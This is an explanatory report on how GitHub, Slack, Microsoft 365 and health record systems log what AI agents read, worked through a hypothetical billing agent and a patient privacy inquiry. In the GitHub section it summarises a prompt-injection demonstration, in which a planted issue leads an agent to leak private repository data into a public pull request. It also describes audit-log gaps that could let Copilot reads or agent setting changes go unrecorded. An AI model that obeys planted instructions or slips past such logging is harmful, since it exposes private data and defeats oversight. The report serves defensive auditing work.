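To compare three agents, suppose Dana asks each one to clone billing-rules, correct the rule and open a pull request. The first is Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub. The second comes from another vendor and runs as an app on GitHub. The third runs on her laptop and uses her token.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Another vendor's agent app | Agent on Dana's laptop |
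| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone or API read | Account and repository; no agent field | Account and repository; no agent field | Dana and the repository; no agent field |
| Opening the pull request | Agent marker, session number and Dana | Probably an agent marker; the company should test it | Dana, with no sign of an agent in the documented design |
| Author of the commit | Copilot, with Dana as co-author | Depends on the vendor's software | Depends on the laptop's settings, usually Dana |
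| Session records from GitHub | Yes, in the preview | None documented | Only if the agent is a Copilot client |

GitHub's usage statistics include the number of jobs and sessions for each outside agent it recognises, such as Claude and Codex, according to its *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*. A manager can use these figures to see that employees started 40 Codex jobs last month, but not which repositories the jobs read. GitHub leaves out activity from agents it can't identify, so a zero in the report does not prove that no agent ran.

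An app can act on GitHub under its own account or with a user's authority. The company should check which name appears in each case, because the same product could leave different log entries depending on how an administrator connected it.

The laptop agent is the hardest to recognise, but a company can make it easier to identify without waiting for GitHub. GitHub includes a token identifier in Git events, API request events and pull request events. If Dana creates a separate token for the agent and the company records its identifier, an investigator can distinguish the agent's actions from hers, as long as she never uses that token herself. The "user_agent" field is weaker evidence because the program making the request supplies the text, and ordinary Git sends much the same text whether Dana or an agent runs it.

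### Who wrote a commit

A pull request contains one or more commits, each a saved set of changes with a message. Four names can attach to the same change:

- The author, who supposedly wrote it.
- The committer, who supposedly saved it in its current form, perhaps after adapting someone else's work.
- The account that pushed it to GitHub.
- The account that opened the pull request.

Git takes a commit's author and committer from settings on the machine that makes the commit, where anyone can enter any name and email address. If the agent uses Dana's settings, Git records her as the author of code she may never have read. The agent could also enter the name of the programmer who introduced the fault on 18 September. GitHub checks the credentials of the accounts that push the commit and open the pull request, so those accounts are better evidence of whose authority the agent used.

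Linking a push event to a particular commit can take work, because the fields that GitHub lists for the event include the repository and the account but no commit or branch. An investigator has to match the push to the commits by time, which becomes difficult on a busy day. A company that expects to need this link can set up a webhook, an automatic notification from GitHub to the company's own server. The notification for a push lists the commits.

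Commits made by Copilot's cloud agent name the correct author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that Copilot is listed as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit message also links to the session's logs. A colleague reviewing the corrected rule can follow the link to find out why the agent changed that line.

The co-author and the link are both text in the commit message, so someone who rewrites the commit can remove them or copy them to another commit. A reviewer can also do this by accident when combining several commits into one before merging, because that creates a new commit with a new message.

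A cryptographic signature protects against such changes by letting GitHub check that someone with a certain private key signed the commit and that nobody has altered it since. Administrators can require signatures on a protected branch, and GitHub logs any change to that requirement. But a signature doesn't show whether a person or a program used the key. If the laptop agent can sign with Dana's key, its commits will have her valid signature, which will make the false attribution more convincing. A separate signing key for the agent would solve this if the company records which key belongs to which agent.

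### What the logs would have shown in the GitHub MCP demonstration

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, a May 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, is a harder test of these records. An attacker posts an issue, a public comment meant for reporting faults, in a user's public repository and includes instructions for an AI agent. When the user asks Claude, connected to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, to look at the open issues, the agent follows those instructions, reads the user's private repositories and puts what it finds in a public pull request. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

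The application asked for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users always allow calls and stop watching. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* adds that the server acts through the user's own account, so it could reach the private repositories. GitHub's records would probably have attributed every step to the user.

The demonstration used a personal account, and an enterprise audit log would not normally have covered it. Suppose instead that both repositories belonged to a company with streaming and API request events turned on. Its records would be uneven:

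- The read of the planted issue would be missing, because GitHub omits API requests to public repositories.
- The reads of private files could appear with their paths, if GitHub includes that kind of request.
- The new pull request would appear as an audit event under the employee's name, and its text would show what leaked.

An investigator would see an employee who read private files and soon afterward published some of their contents, but could not tell from these entries whether an agent had been deceived or the employee had leaked the data on purpose. The planted issue might still be on GitHub and, unless the attacker had edited it, suggest that the agent was deceived. The investigator would need the session trace to prove that the agent had read the issue before acting.

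The API request events would still help measure the damage, because the pull request shows only what the agent published, and the agent may have read much more. Invariant Labs recommends restricting an agent to one repository per session. The API request events could not show whether an agent had followed this rule, because they have no session number and several sessions may use the same token.

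### The GitHub part of Dana's task

If the billing assistant's connector uses Dana's token, as in the examples above, these are the records of its work on 6 October:

| Time | What happened | What GitHub recorded | Available from GitHub on 20 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:06 | The agent cloned billing-rules | Dana, the repository and the token | No; the event expired on 13 October |
| After 10:06 | The agent opened files in its copy | Nothing | No |
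| 10:14 | The agent pushed the corrected rule | Dana, the repository and the token | No; the event expired on 13 October |
| 10:14 | The agent opened the pull request | Dana, the title, the link and the token | Yes, until 4 April 2027 |
| 10:14 | The commit reached GitHub | The changed line, with whatever author the agent's settings gave | Yes, while the company keeps it in the repository |

In November, without a stream or an export, the company can show that someone using Dana's account proposed the correction. It has no GitHub entry for the clone, although the correction suggests that someone read the old rule. With a stream, it would also have entries for the clone and the push. If it had also given the agent a separate token, it could attribute all three events to the billing assistant.

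The privacy officer could not tell from any of these records whether the agent opened the file of deleted test patients. If that file contained real data from patient 4471, the company would have to check the agent's session trace to find out.

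## Chat channels and shared documents in Slack and Microsoft 365

Dana's agent began its task in Slack, where it ran a search at 10:02 and read #billing-errors and #rule-changes just after. The privacy officer has reason to ask about this activity too, because people paste patient information into chat. If a colleague had copied a few lines of patient 4471's chart into #billing-errors, the agent could have read them there without opening the EHR system.

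Slack may have recorded all three accesses or none of them, depending on the company's plan and which of Slack's interfaces the connector used.

### What Slack's audit log contains

Slack provides its audit log only on Enterprise plans. According to Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*, each event has an actor, an action, an entity (the thing acted on) and a context, which is usually the workspace. If an app triggered the event, the entry also includes the app's name, ID and permissions. In Slack's sample event, an app creates a channel under its own bot account, which is listed as the actor. An agent set up this way would appear in the log under its own name, without Dana's.

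The log does not contain the text of messages. Slack refers companies that want to monitor text to separate products for legal discovery or for preventing data leaks. The messages are usually still in Slack, so an investigator only needs the log to show which ones the agent fetched.

Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions* lists several hundred event types. Most record changes, such as a new channel or a different retention period. A few record reads: someone downloads or views a file, opens a canvas (a shared document inside Slack), or looks into a public channel without being a member. The list has no event for a member reading a channel in the usual way. Sumo Logic, which sells log analysis, warns customers that reading messages without clicking or downloading anything may leave no entry.

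That omission is understandable for people, who scroll past hundreds of messages a day, but harder to justify for an agent, which makes a few deliberate requests that Slack could log with little overhead.

### Events for Slack's MCP server

Slack released its own MCP server in February 2026. The August 2026 version of the event list has eleven events for agents that use the server, and their names all begin with "mcp_slack_".

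| Kind of access | What the events cover |
| --- | --- |
| Read | A channel, a thread, a canvas, a user's profile |
| Search | Public content, public and private content, channels, users |
| Change | Sending a message, creating a canvas, updating a canvas |

The event for the read at 10:03 would be "mcp_slack_read_channel_tool_called", which Slack defines as an AI app reading a channel's contents on behalf of a user. Slack publishes no sample of it. If it follows the general format, a shortened entry with invented values might look like this:

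```json
{
  "action": "mcp_slack_read_channel_tool_called",
  "date_create": 1791280980,
  "actor": { "type": "user", "user": { "id": "W118", "name": "Dana" } },
  "entity": { "type": "channel", "channel": { "id": "C0412", "name": "billing-errors" } },
  "context": {
    "location": { "type": "workspace", "name": "medbill" },
    "session_id": null,
    "app": { "id": "A7730", "name": "Billing assistant" }
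  }
}
```

This is a good entry compared with GitHub's events for clones and fetches, because it names both Dana and the software that acted for her. Slack requires every MCP client to use a registered Slack app with a fixed ID, partly so it can associate requests with the app in its logs. But if the company connected through a ready-made client such as Claude.ai, the entry would presumably name that client rather than the particular agent using it.

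The session number is empty here because it is empty in Slack's sample of an event triggered by an app. Without it, an investigator could connect the read at 10:03 with the one at 10:04 only by Dana's name and the close timing. The documented format also has no field for individual messages, and Slack's tool can fetch a channel's complete history, so the investigator would have to assume that the agent may have read all of #billing-errors.

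Slack has also added tools faster than it has added events. Slack (2026) announced five new tools in May, including one that reads files and one that creates channels. By October the server could also schedule messages, upload files and edit lists, which are Slack's tables. The August event list has no MCP event for any of these.

Slack probably logs the use of some of the new tools as ordinary events instead. Creating a public channel has its own event, whoever does it. The nearest match for reading a file is "file_downloaded", which also covers viewing a file within Slack, but Slack does not say whether the MCP tool triggers it. An investigator who filters the log for "mcp_slack_" could therefore miss that the agent read a spreadsheet of patients.

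### How Slack marks its own assistant

Slack logs the actions of its built-in assistant, Slackbot, differently. When Slackbot acts for a user, Slack adds the field "acting_agent: Slackbot" to the ordinary event, along with the channel, time and thread of a related message. If that message is the user's request, as seems likely, an investigator can trace the action to the instruction behind it, which almost no other log allows. In Slack's example, Slackbot edits a canvas and the related message is in a direct conversation, so an administrator might need a special export to read it.

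Slack goes further in its marketing material and claims that every AI action generates an audit log with the acting user, the action and "the relevant context". The event list includes entries for a user requesting an AI summary, an AI app reading a calendar, and Slackbot running a query in Salesforce. But nothing in the documentation suggests that the entry for a summary lists the messages summarized. The claim also concerns Slack's own AI features and doesn't cover an outside agent like the billing assistant.

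### The same read through the ordinary Web API

Agents can also read Slack through the Web API, which predates the MCP server. The published event list has no event for calls to the methods that return a channel's messages ("conversations.history"), return a thread ("conversations.replies"), or run a search ("assistant.search.context"). The closest events cover a user previewing a public channel, someone forwarding a private message, and an administrator exporting whole channels.

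As far as Slack's documentation shows, an agent could fetch the same messages for Dana by either route but appear in the audit log for only one of them.

Slack says that its log supports only a subset of possible events and that its documented list is certainly incomplete, so an event missing from the list could still exist. For example, the passage on Slackbot mentions a "file_opened" event that appears in none of the tables. Anyone can get the current list from the Audit Logs API without logging in, so a company can check whether Slack has added an event since August. To find out what its own log records, the company can have an app read a quiet test channel through the Web API and then look for the entry.

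Many agents will use the Web API because Slack recommends it. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* tells developers to search first and then fetch the surrounding messages with "conversations.history" or the full thread with "conversations.replies". Slack gives similar advice in its guide to managing an agent's context. If developers follow this advice, their agents' reads will have no documented audit event.

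Approving an app only for MCP doesn't solve this, because the MCP tool needs the "history" permissions on Dana's token to read a channel, and the Web API method uses the same permissions. Slack also lets developers reuse an existing app for MCP. An update could therefore switch the connector from the MCP server to the Web API without new approval, and its reads would probably stop appearing in the log. A company that wants those reads logged should require its connectors to use the MCP server and check the connectors' code after each update.

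Slack's *Anomalous events* describes alerts for an unexpected volume of API calls, tools that can copy data in bulk, and suspicious searches. These alerts name the user involved but not the channels, and three requests in two minutes would be unlikely to trigger one. Slack also slows bulk copying by some commercial apps, but it exempted apps that a company builds for itself (Slack, 2025).

### What a search gives the agent

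A search request like the one at 10:02 covers every channel the user can access and, with the right permissions, private channels and direct messages. For each match, Slack returns the text, the author and the channel, and can include the messages just before and after.

Suppose the search for "visit length" matched three messages in #billing-errors, four in #rule-changes, and one in a private channel where two of Dana's colleagues had discussed another patient's complaint. The agent has then read part of that conversation, although it never opened the channel.

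Slack logs such a search through MCP as "mcp_slack_search_public_and_private_tool_called". The name gives only the scope of the search, and Slack documents no field for the channels or messages returned. The entry would be of the same kind whether the agent received a private message about a patient, eight harmless public ones or nothing. The general format has room for one entity, which can hardly be a list of channels when the search covers the whole workspace.

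The search terms may be available in an export that Slack offers Enterprise customers, which lists the searches made in the last 90 days and can be sorted by member, term and date. Running the export requires a custom role with permission to see search queries. Slack does not say whether the export includes searches that an app made on a member's behalf, and it does not mention search results.

An investigator could rerun the search in November, but the results might differ because people will have written new messages and edited or deleted old ones, and Dana may have joined or left private channels. In workspaces that have Slack's AI search, a query phrased as a question can also return messages on the same topic that contain none of its words. It would be hard to prove afterwards which of those messages the agent had received.

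The agent's application had the exact results at 10:02, but Slack restricts what it may do with them. Developers who use the Real-time Search API must not store or copy any data they retrieve. A session trace with the full search results would seem to break that rule. The trace could keep only channel IDs and message times, which is all an investigator needs to find the messages in Slack. But Slack's wording has no exception for identifiers, so the company should get Slack's agreement first.

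### Copilot's record of what it read in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Outlook email, Teams chat and the document store SharePoint, keeps a more detailed record for its own assistant. Suppose the company also had a Word document explaining its billing rules, and Dana asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise it. If the company has auditing turned on, Microsoft needs no further setup to write a "CopilotInteraction" record for the exchange.

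Microsoft includes a field called "AccessedResources" in this record, which lists what Copilot used to answer. For each item it can contain:

- an identifier, which may be that of a single file, email or Teams message;
- the name, type and address;
- whether Copilot read, created or modified it;
- whether the action succeeded, and which policy blocked it if it did not;
- the sensitivity label, if the company has classified the item;
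- whether Microsoft detected instructions planted in the item to mislead an AI.

The record also includes the user, the time, the agent and its version, and the AI model. It identifies the prompt and the response by number and omits their text.

As documented, this list covers most of a complete access record. It gives each Teams message its own identifier, whereas Slack's event for reading a channel has no documented field for messages. It also includes failed and blocked attempts, and a warning about planted instructions that would have helped in a case like Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration.

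Logs this detailed can create extra work in lawsuits, a concern that Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* relays from the law firm Redgrave. If the log shows that Copilot consulted twenty files to answer one question, the other side may demand all twenty, even if nobody at the company read them.

### Agents from other companies

The billing assistant is not a Microsoft product, and Microsoft logs such agents differently. It writes a "ConnectedAIAppInteraction" record for custom-built or outside AI applications that a company has registered in its Microsoft 365 environment, and an "AIAppInteraction" record for outside applications that the company has not registered.

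A normal subscription covers the logs of Microsoft's own Copilots and of agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools. For the logs of non-Microsoft AI applications, the company has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft then charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. This billing applies to all "AIAppInteraction" records and some "ConnectedAIAppInteraction" records.

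If Dana's company never turned this on, a search for the billing assistant's interactions would return nothing, and an investigator could easily conclude that the agent had never been there. Charging by the record also makes the busiest agents the most expensive to log, though they are the ones a company most needs to watch. A record of an interaction with an outside application may not list the SharePoint files the application read, so the company should test whether it does before paying.

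SharePoint administrators can also see which agents use which sites. Microsoft's *Monitor agent access to SharePoint and OneDrive* describes a report that covers the last 1, 7, 14 or 28 days. The report requires a Copilot licence, and some customers must first turn on data collection. Collection starts only then, and it pauses if nobody generates a report for three months. The web page shows the 100 sites with the most agents and the top 20 agents for each site. A downloaded report can cover up to a million sites.

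The report would help an administrator who wants to know why a recruitment agent is reading the finance department's site this week. It is much less useful to the privacy officer because it counts agents by site and does not name files, and on 20 November it would go back only to 23 October. Each new report replaces the previous one for the same period, so the old one is lost unless somebody downloaded it. Microsoft also says the audit data behind the report "may not include every audit event".

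### Copilot reads that left no file name

That warning has some history behind it. In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, wanted to generate Copilot entries in an audit log to test a product his company was developing. He noticed that the entries were unreliable. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he describes a simple comparison:

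1. He asked Copilot to summarise a file. Copilot did, and the log showed that it had accessed the file for him.
2. He asked for a summary again, but told Copilot not to give him a link to the file.
3. Copilot summarised the file as before, and the log did not show the access.

Korman calls the log in the last case empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an event that lacked the file's name. Either way, an investigator could not tell from the log which file Copilot had read. Korman found that the trick worked on any file, including files he had not opened through Copilot before. An employee about to join a competitor could have used it to go through the company's documents unnoticed.

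It could also happen by accident, as it did to Korman, because people have ordinary reasons to ask for an answer without links. His account does not give the cause, but the behaviour suggests that Copilot's log depended on the sources shown in the answer, when it should have depended on the files Copilot retrieved.

Microsoft writes a "FileAccessed" event when a person opens a SharePoint file, but only a "CopilotInteraction" record when Copilot opens the file for them. Korman thinks this is the right design, because the person did not open the file directly. However, anyone who wants a list of everyone who has read a document has to search for both kinds of record.

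Korman reported the problem on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, and on 2 August Microsoft told him a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then repeated the test, asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or including it as a reference. This time the audit record listed the files.

Microsoft did not assign the flaw a CVE number, which would have identified it in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It told Korman that it issues these numbers when customers have to act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When he objected that Microsoft's published policy was different, it replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this fits the policy but disagrees with the policy. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers, and he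 reports no separate reason for this.

The reasoning works for a flaw that disappears with the update, but this fix cannot restore the missing log entries. Customers still needed to stop treating their older Copilot logs as complete. Korman points to companies that use those logs to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and to lawsuits in which audit logs serve as evidence.

Michael Bargury, a founder of the AI security company Zenity, had shown the gap before Korman reported it, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. If an investigator finds no record of Copilot accessing a file before 18 August 2025, that is weak evidence that it didn't. The number of missing entries is unknown, and Korman's evidence is a handful of his own tests, but Microsoft reproduced the problem and thought it serious enough to fix.

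### Missing events in Copilot Studio

A few weeks later, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found another gap, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) compared the log with Microsoft's documentation, according to which administrative activities are logged by default. The researchers created an agent, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it, then waited a full day in case the entries were late. The log contained the agent's creation and a general API event, but none of the four events below.

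| Event (each name begins with "BotUpdateOperation-") | What it records | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Oct. 2025, after a fix | Nov. 2025–March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BotAuthUpdate | A change to how users log in to the agent | Missing | Logged | Occasional or missing |
| BotAppInsightsUpdate | A change to the agent's detailed logging, including its conversations | Missing | Logged | Occasional or missing |
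| BotShare | Sharing the agent with other users | Missing | Logged | No new problem reported |
| BotPublish | Publishing a new version | Missing | Logged | No new problem reported |

These are administrative events, but they affect whether a company can see what an agent reads. Datadog describes an attacker with permission to edit an agent that can search internal documents. The attacker removes the login requirement, turns off detailed logging and publishes the new version, so anyone can then question the agent anonymously. Microsoft writes a "CopilotInteraction" record only when a user has logged in, so those conversations would leave no such record. The log would also not show who had opened the agent to anonymous users.

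Microsoft rated this problem "important" too and fixed it by early October 2025. In November, Datadog found that the two events about login and logging settings were missing again. One of them returned in January, but only some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The events were still unreliable when Datadog published its findings eight days later.

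Datadog has an interest in the subject because it sells software that searches these logs, but any customer can repeat the procedure it published. Its results and Korman's show that an event in a vendor's documentation may be absent from the customer's log. One successful test is not enough, since all four events worked in October and two had failed by mid-November. A company that depends on an event should trigger it on purpose, look for the entry a day later, and repeat the test every few months. For Slack, the same testing would answer most of the open questions about the MCP events.

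### The Slack part of Dana's task

If Dana's company has an Enterprise plan and the connector uses her token, Slack's log for 6 October would depend on the connector's route.

| Time | What the agent did | Through Slack's MCP server | Through the Web API | What Slack's log leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:02 | Searched for the invoice number and "visit length" | Dana, the app and the scope of the search | No documented event | Which messages came back, and from which channels |
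| 10:03 | Read #billing-errors | Dana, the app and probably the channel | No documented event | Which messages the agent fetched |
| 10:04 | Read #rule-changes | Dana, the app and probably the channel | No documented event | Which messages the agent fetched |

These entries should still be available on 20 November, because Slack's audit data goes back to March 2018. If the search export includes searches by apps, the company could retrieve the search terms until 4 January 2027. On a cheaper plan, the company would have no audit log, and the agent's own records would be the only evidence.

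With the MCP entries, the company can partly answer the privacy officer. Someone with access to both channels can search them for patient 4471's name and number. If neither channel mentions the patient, and nobody has deleted or edited the relevant messages since October, then the reads at 10:03 and 10:04 exposed nothing from the chart. The company can't rule out exposure from the 10:02 search this way, because the matching messages could have come from any channel Dana could open that morning.

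## Patient records in electronic health record systems

The chart read at 10:08 should be easier to trace than the Slack search, because hospitals were logging who opened a chart long before anyone connected an AI agent to one. A doctor in an emergency department may need the record of any patient who arrives, so hospitals give staff broad access and use the logs to check afterwards what they opened.

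Some staff abuse that access to look up neighbours, former partners or celebrities. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington state, paid \$240,000 to settle a federal investigation into 23 security guards who had allegedly looked through the records of 419 patients without a work reason. The guards were accused only of reading records, so exposing a case like this requires a log of reads.

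An employee could also snoop by asking an agent about a neighbour's diagnosis. Hospitals look for snooping by checking whether the person who opened a chart shares a surname or address with the patient, or had no part in the patient's care. If thirty employees work through one service account, the hospital can't make these checks because the account doesn't identify which employee was responsible.

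### What HIPAA requires and what it leaves open

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers electronic records and binds hospitals and their "business associates", companies such as Dana's that handle patient data for them. The two most relevant requirements are in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, the online text of the rule. An organisation must assign each user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity", and must have some mechanism to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain patient data.

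The second requirement is a single sentence that doesn't mention reads, list the fields of a log entry or specify how often anyone must look at the log. The detailed read logs in many hospitals therefore exist more because of product certification and fear of snooping than because of the wording of HIPAA.

The rule is also vague about agents. Its 2003 text limits access to "persons or software programs" that have received access rights, but does not specify whether a program acting for a user needs its own identifier. An EHR system that records "user 118" when Dana's agent opens a chart arguably satisfies the rule, though the entry does not show that an agent was involved. A shared service account is harder to defend, because the EHR log entries cannot be traced to an individual user.

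It is unsettled how long an organisation must keep its logs. HIPAA requires certain documentation to be kept for six years from when it was created or last in effect, whichever is later, according to FindLaw's *§ 45.164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*. This requirement clearly covers written policies. It also covers records of any "activity" that the rule requires an organisation to document, and according to the audit firm Schellman, the dispute comes from the word "activity". A 2017 newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described audit trails as records of "system activity", which suggests that the six-year requirement covers them, but it gave no retention period for logs.

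Boston University requires its health units to keep documentation of access reviews and system-activity reviews for six years. This is narrower than keeping every log entry, because a note that someone reviewed October's log does not include the read at 10:08. Dana's company would be safer agreeing in writing with the hospital to keep the log entries themselves until October 2032.

HHS proposed an extensive update to the Security Rule in January 2025, but it won't settle these points soon. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) adds that the proposal went from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and that such dates are only projections. Even if finalized, the proposal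 may not fill the main gap. SaltyCloud's *HIPAA Security Audit* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, interprets it as requiring real-time logging without prescribing the fields.

### What patients can find out

Under HIPAA, patient 4471 can ask for a list of the disclosures of their data over the past six years. The list may leave out disclosures for treatment, payment (which includes sharing charts with a billing company) and the organisation's routine operations. The hospital could therefore answer the request correctly without mentioning Dana or her agent.

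Congress told HHS in 2009 to narrow this exception for electronic records. In 2011 HHS proposed an "access report" that would have listed everyone who had viewed a patient's electronic record, but it never adopted the proposal.

Patients have stronger rights under European Union law. The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, gives them a right to learn who accessed their electronic health data through the services that health professionals use, when they did so, and which data they accessed. This information must remain available for at least three years after each access. As adopted, the regulation applies this right to the first categories of data from March 2029. It refers to healthcare providers and individuals who accessed the data, so a patient might still see only a person's name when an agent read the data.

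### Certified products and the HTI-5 rule

In the United States, the more detailed logging requirements apply to the EHR product. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs a certification programme, and hospitals must use certified products to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024.

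ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* (2025) requires products certified for these capabilities to record actions on health information, including queries. If the log can be switched off, only a limited set of users may do so. The product must be unable to change, overwrite or delete the recorded actions, and it must be able to detect alterations to the log.

ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2025) refers to ASTM E2147-18, a specification for health-system logs from the standards body ASTM, for the contents of a log entry. It also requires a system clock synchronised over the network. Without synchronisation, an investigator comparing the EHR log with Slack's could put the 10:04 and 10:08 reads in the wrong order.

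These requirements have two weaknesses. First, ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2020) states that developers have met the main logging criterion by self-declaration since September 2017, so certification does not prove that anyone independently tested the log. Second, a product certified only for its API can meet an abridged version instead. ONC's *Auditing actions on health information* (2020) says this version omits capabilities that would probably not apply to such a product, such as recording whether the log is on. Agents usually access records through an API, so a hospital should ask which version its API product meets.

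ONC nearly removed these criteria in 2026. A proposed deregulation rule, HTI-5, would have cut 34 of ONC's 60 certification criteria. The agency's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the tamper-resistance and audit-report criteria among those to be removed. The American Hospital Association objected that dropping all 13 privacy and security criteria could shift risk and cost from developers to providers, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

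ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, removing 14 certification criteria. It kept the privacy and security criteria but said it would consider its approach to them in future rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The next rule, HTI-6, could be proposed before the end of the year. Because the privacy and security criteria could still change, a hospital that depends on these log features should require them in its contract with the EHR vendor.

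ONC also declined to adopt wording that would have expressly included autonomous AI in the definitions of "access" and "use" of health information. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) places that wording in the rules against withholding data. It would have affected whether an agent could get access to the data, but would not have added the agent's name to the log.

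### A FHIR record of Dana's agent

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard through which many EHR systems exchange data. It divides a chart into "resources", such as a patient, an encounter or a document, and has a resource called AuditEvent for log entries. In FHIR's widely used fourth release, a good entry for the read at 10:08 could look like this, with invented values and without the web addresses that identify each set of codes:

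```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "type": { "code": "rest" },
  "subtype": [ { "code": "read" } ],
  "action": "R",
  "recorded": "2026-10-06T10:08:14Z",
  "outcome": "0",
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "text": "AI agent" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/billing-assistant-3-2" },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "type": { "text": "Person the agent acted for" },
      "who": { "display": "Dana, user 118" },
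      "requestor": true,
      "purposeOfUse": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "HPAYMT" } ] } ]
    }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "display": "EHR production server" } },
  "entity": [
    { "what": { "reference": "Patient/4471" } },
    { "what": { "reference": "Encounter/4471-0922" } }
  ]
}
```

The opening fields show that a program read something through the web API, that the read succeeded (outcome code "0"), and when the system recorded it. Other outcome codes mark failures of increasing severity, so a system can log a refused request in the same format.

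FHIR uses "agent" to mean anyone or anything that took part in the event, not specifically an AI, so Dana is an agent here too. The list can hold several agents, and FHIR represents software as a "Device", so the billing assistant can have an entry separate from Dana's.

The "requestor" field marks whoever initiated the event, and FHIR allows at most one requestor per event. It is hard to choose one for an AI agent's action, because Dana set the task but the language model chose to open the encounter. Marking Dana correctly shows whose authority the agent used, but a reader could conclude that she asked for the encounter. Readers need the session trace to see who chose to open it.

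"HPAYMT" is the code for healthcare payment, a category of purpose that doesn't identify invoice 20881. If the connector attaches the same code to every request, an entry for an agent opening the wrong patient's chart would look just as proper.

The "source" field identifies the system that reported the event, which may not be where the request came from. If a gateway and the EHR system both write an AuditEvent for the same read, this field helps an investigator avoid counting the read twice.

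The "entity" entries identify what the agent accessed. Here they name the patient and the encounter separately, so the privacy officer can search by either and see that this event did not involve an older psychiatric admission. For payment work, HIPAA generally limits a company to the minimum data necessary, and nobody can check compliance from an entry that names only "Patient/4471".

One tool call can produce several log events. In FHIR, the encounter contains the start and end of the visit, and the written visit summary is normally a separate document. If the agent's tool fetched both, the log should contain at least two reads, and the example above is only the first. An investigator who found only that event could wrongly conclude that the agent saw the visit's length but none of the doctor's text.

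This release has no dedicated field for the agent's session. The fifth release adds a "basedOn" field that can point to a task, and the billing query would fit naturally there. Until an EHR system supports that field, a vendor could add the session number as another entity.

### The IHE patterns

AuditEvent is flexible enough that two vendors could log the same read differently. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which publishes guides for applying health data standards, narrows the choices in its Basic Audit Log Patterns. These cover creating, reading, updating, deleting and querying data, with versions for data about an identifiable patient.

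Under the pattern, a log entry for a read of patient data should identify the client software, the server, the object and the patient, plus the user if there is one. It can also include an identifier for the individual request. In Dana's case, the connector would be the client and Dana would be the user. The vendor would still have to add the billing assistant to the entry, because the connector's name may not show which agent used it.

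Other patterns cover requests that a program makes with an OAuth token. They copy details such as the user, the client and the token's identifier into the event. An investigator could use that identifier to find out from the authorization server which agent received the token, even if the EHR system ignored the agent's name.

ONC's logging criteria refer to ASTM's specification, so a certified EHR system can keep its log in another format. A hospital that wants these fields should ask the vendor for a real exported log entry before it connects an agent.

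### Four ways into the chart

| How the agent reaches the EHR system | Who the log is likely to name | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A feature that the EHR vendor built in | The user, a system account or both | Whether the entry marks AI use and lists the notes the feature read |
| An app that a user authorises through SMART on FHIR | The user and the app | Whether the app serves more than one agent |
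| Back-end service access | The registered program | Whether another log names the person it worked for |
| A person's screen | The person | Whether anything separates the agent's clicks from the person's |

Epic and Oracle Health, two of the largest EHR vendors, both offer AI features inside their products. Each vendor controls both the agent and the log, so it could record both the user and the agent, as GitLab does for its own agents. Recording what the agent read is harder. To summarise a chart, a feature might read two hundred notes and show the doctor one paragraph. A log entry that records only "summary viewed" would omit nearly everything the model read. A hospital can test what the log captures by using an invented patient whose chart contains a known number of notes.

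Outside apps commonly connect to EHR systems through SMART on FHIR, which builds on OAuth. An app can start from inside an open chart, and the EHR system can then pass it the current patient and encounter. It can also start separately and send the user to the EHR system's login page, as Dana's connector does.

A permission scope beginning with "patient/" covers one selected patient, while one beginning with "user/" covers whatever that user may see. For a question about a single invoice, a token limited to patient 4471 would have been the better choice, because the agent could not have used it to open another patient's chart. Investigators would then have had to check only that patient's records.

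The EHR system knows both the user and the registered app when it receives such a token, so it can log both.

Back-end access works without a user. An administrator registers the program in advance, and the program proves its identity by signing its token request with a private key. The token has "system/" scopes, which can give access to many patients' records. Back-end access suits a nightly check of all new invoices better than Dana's task, because the EHR log would not name her.

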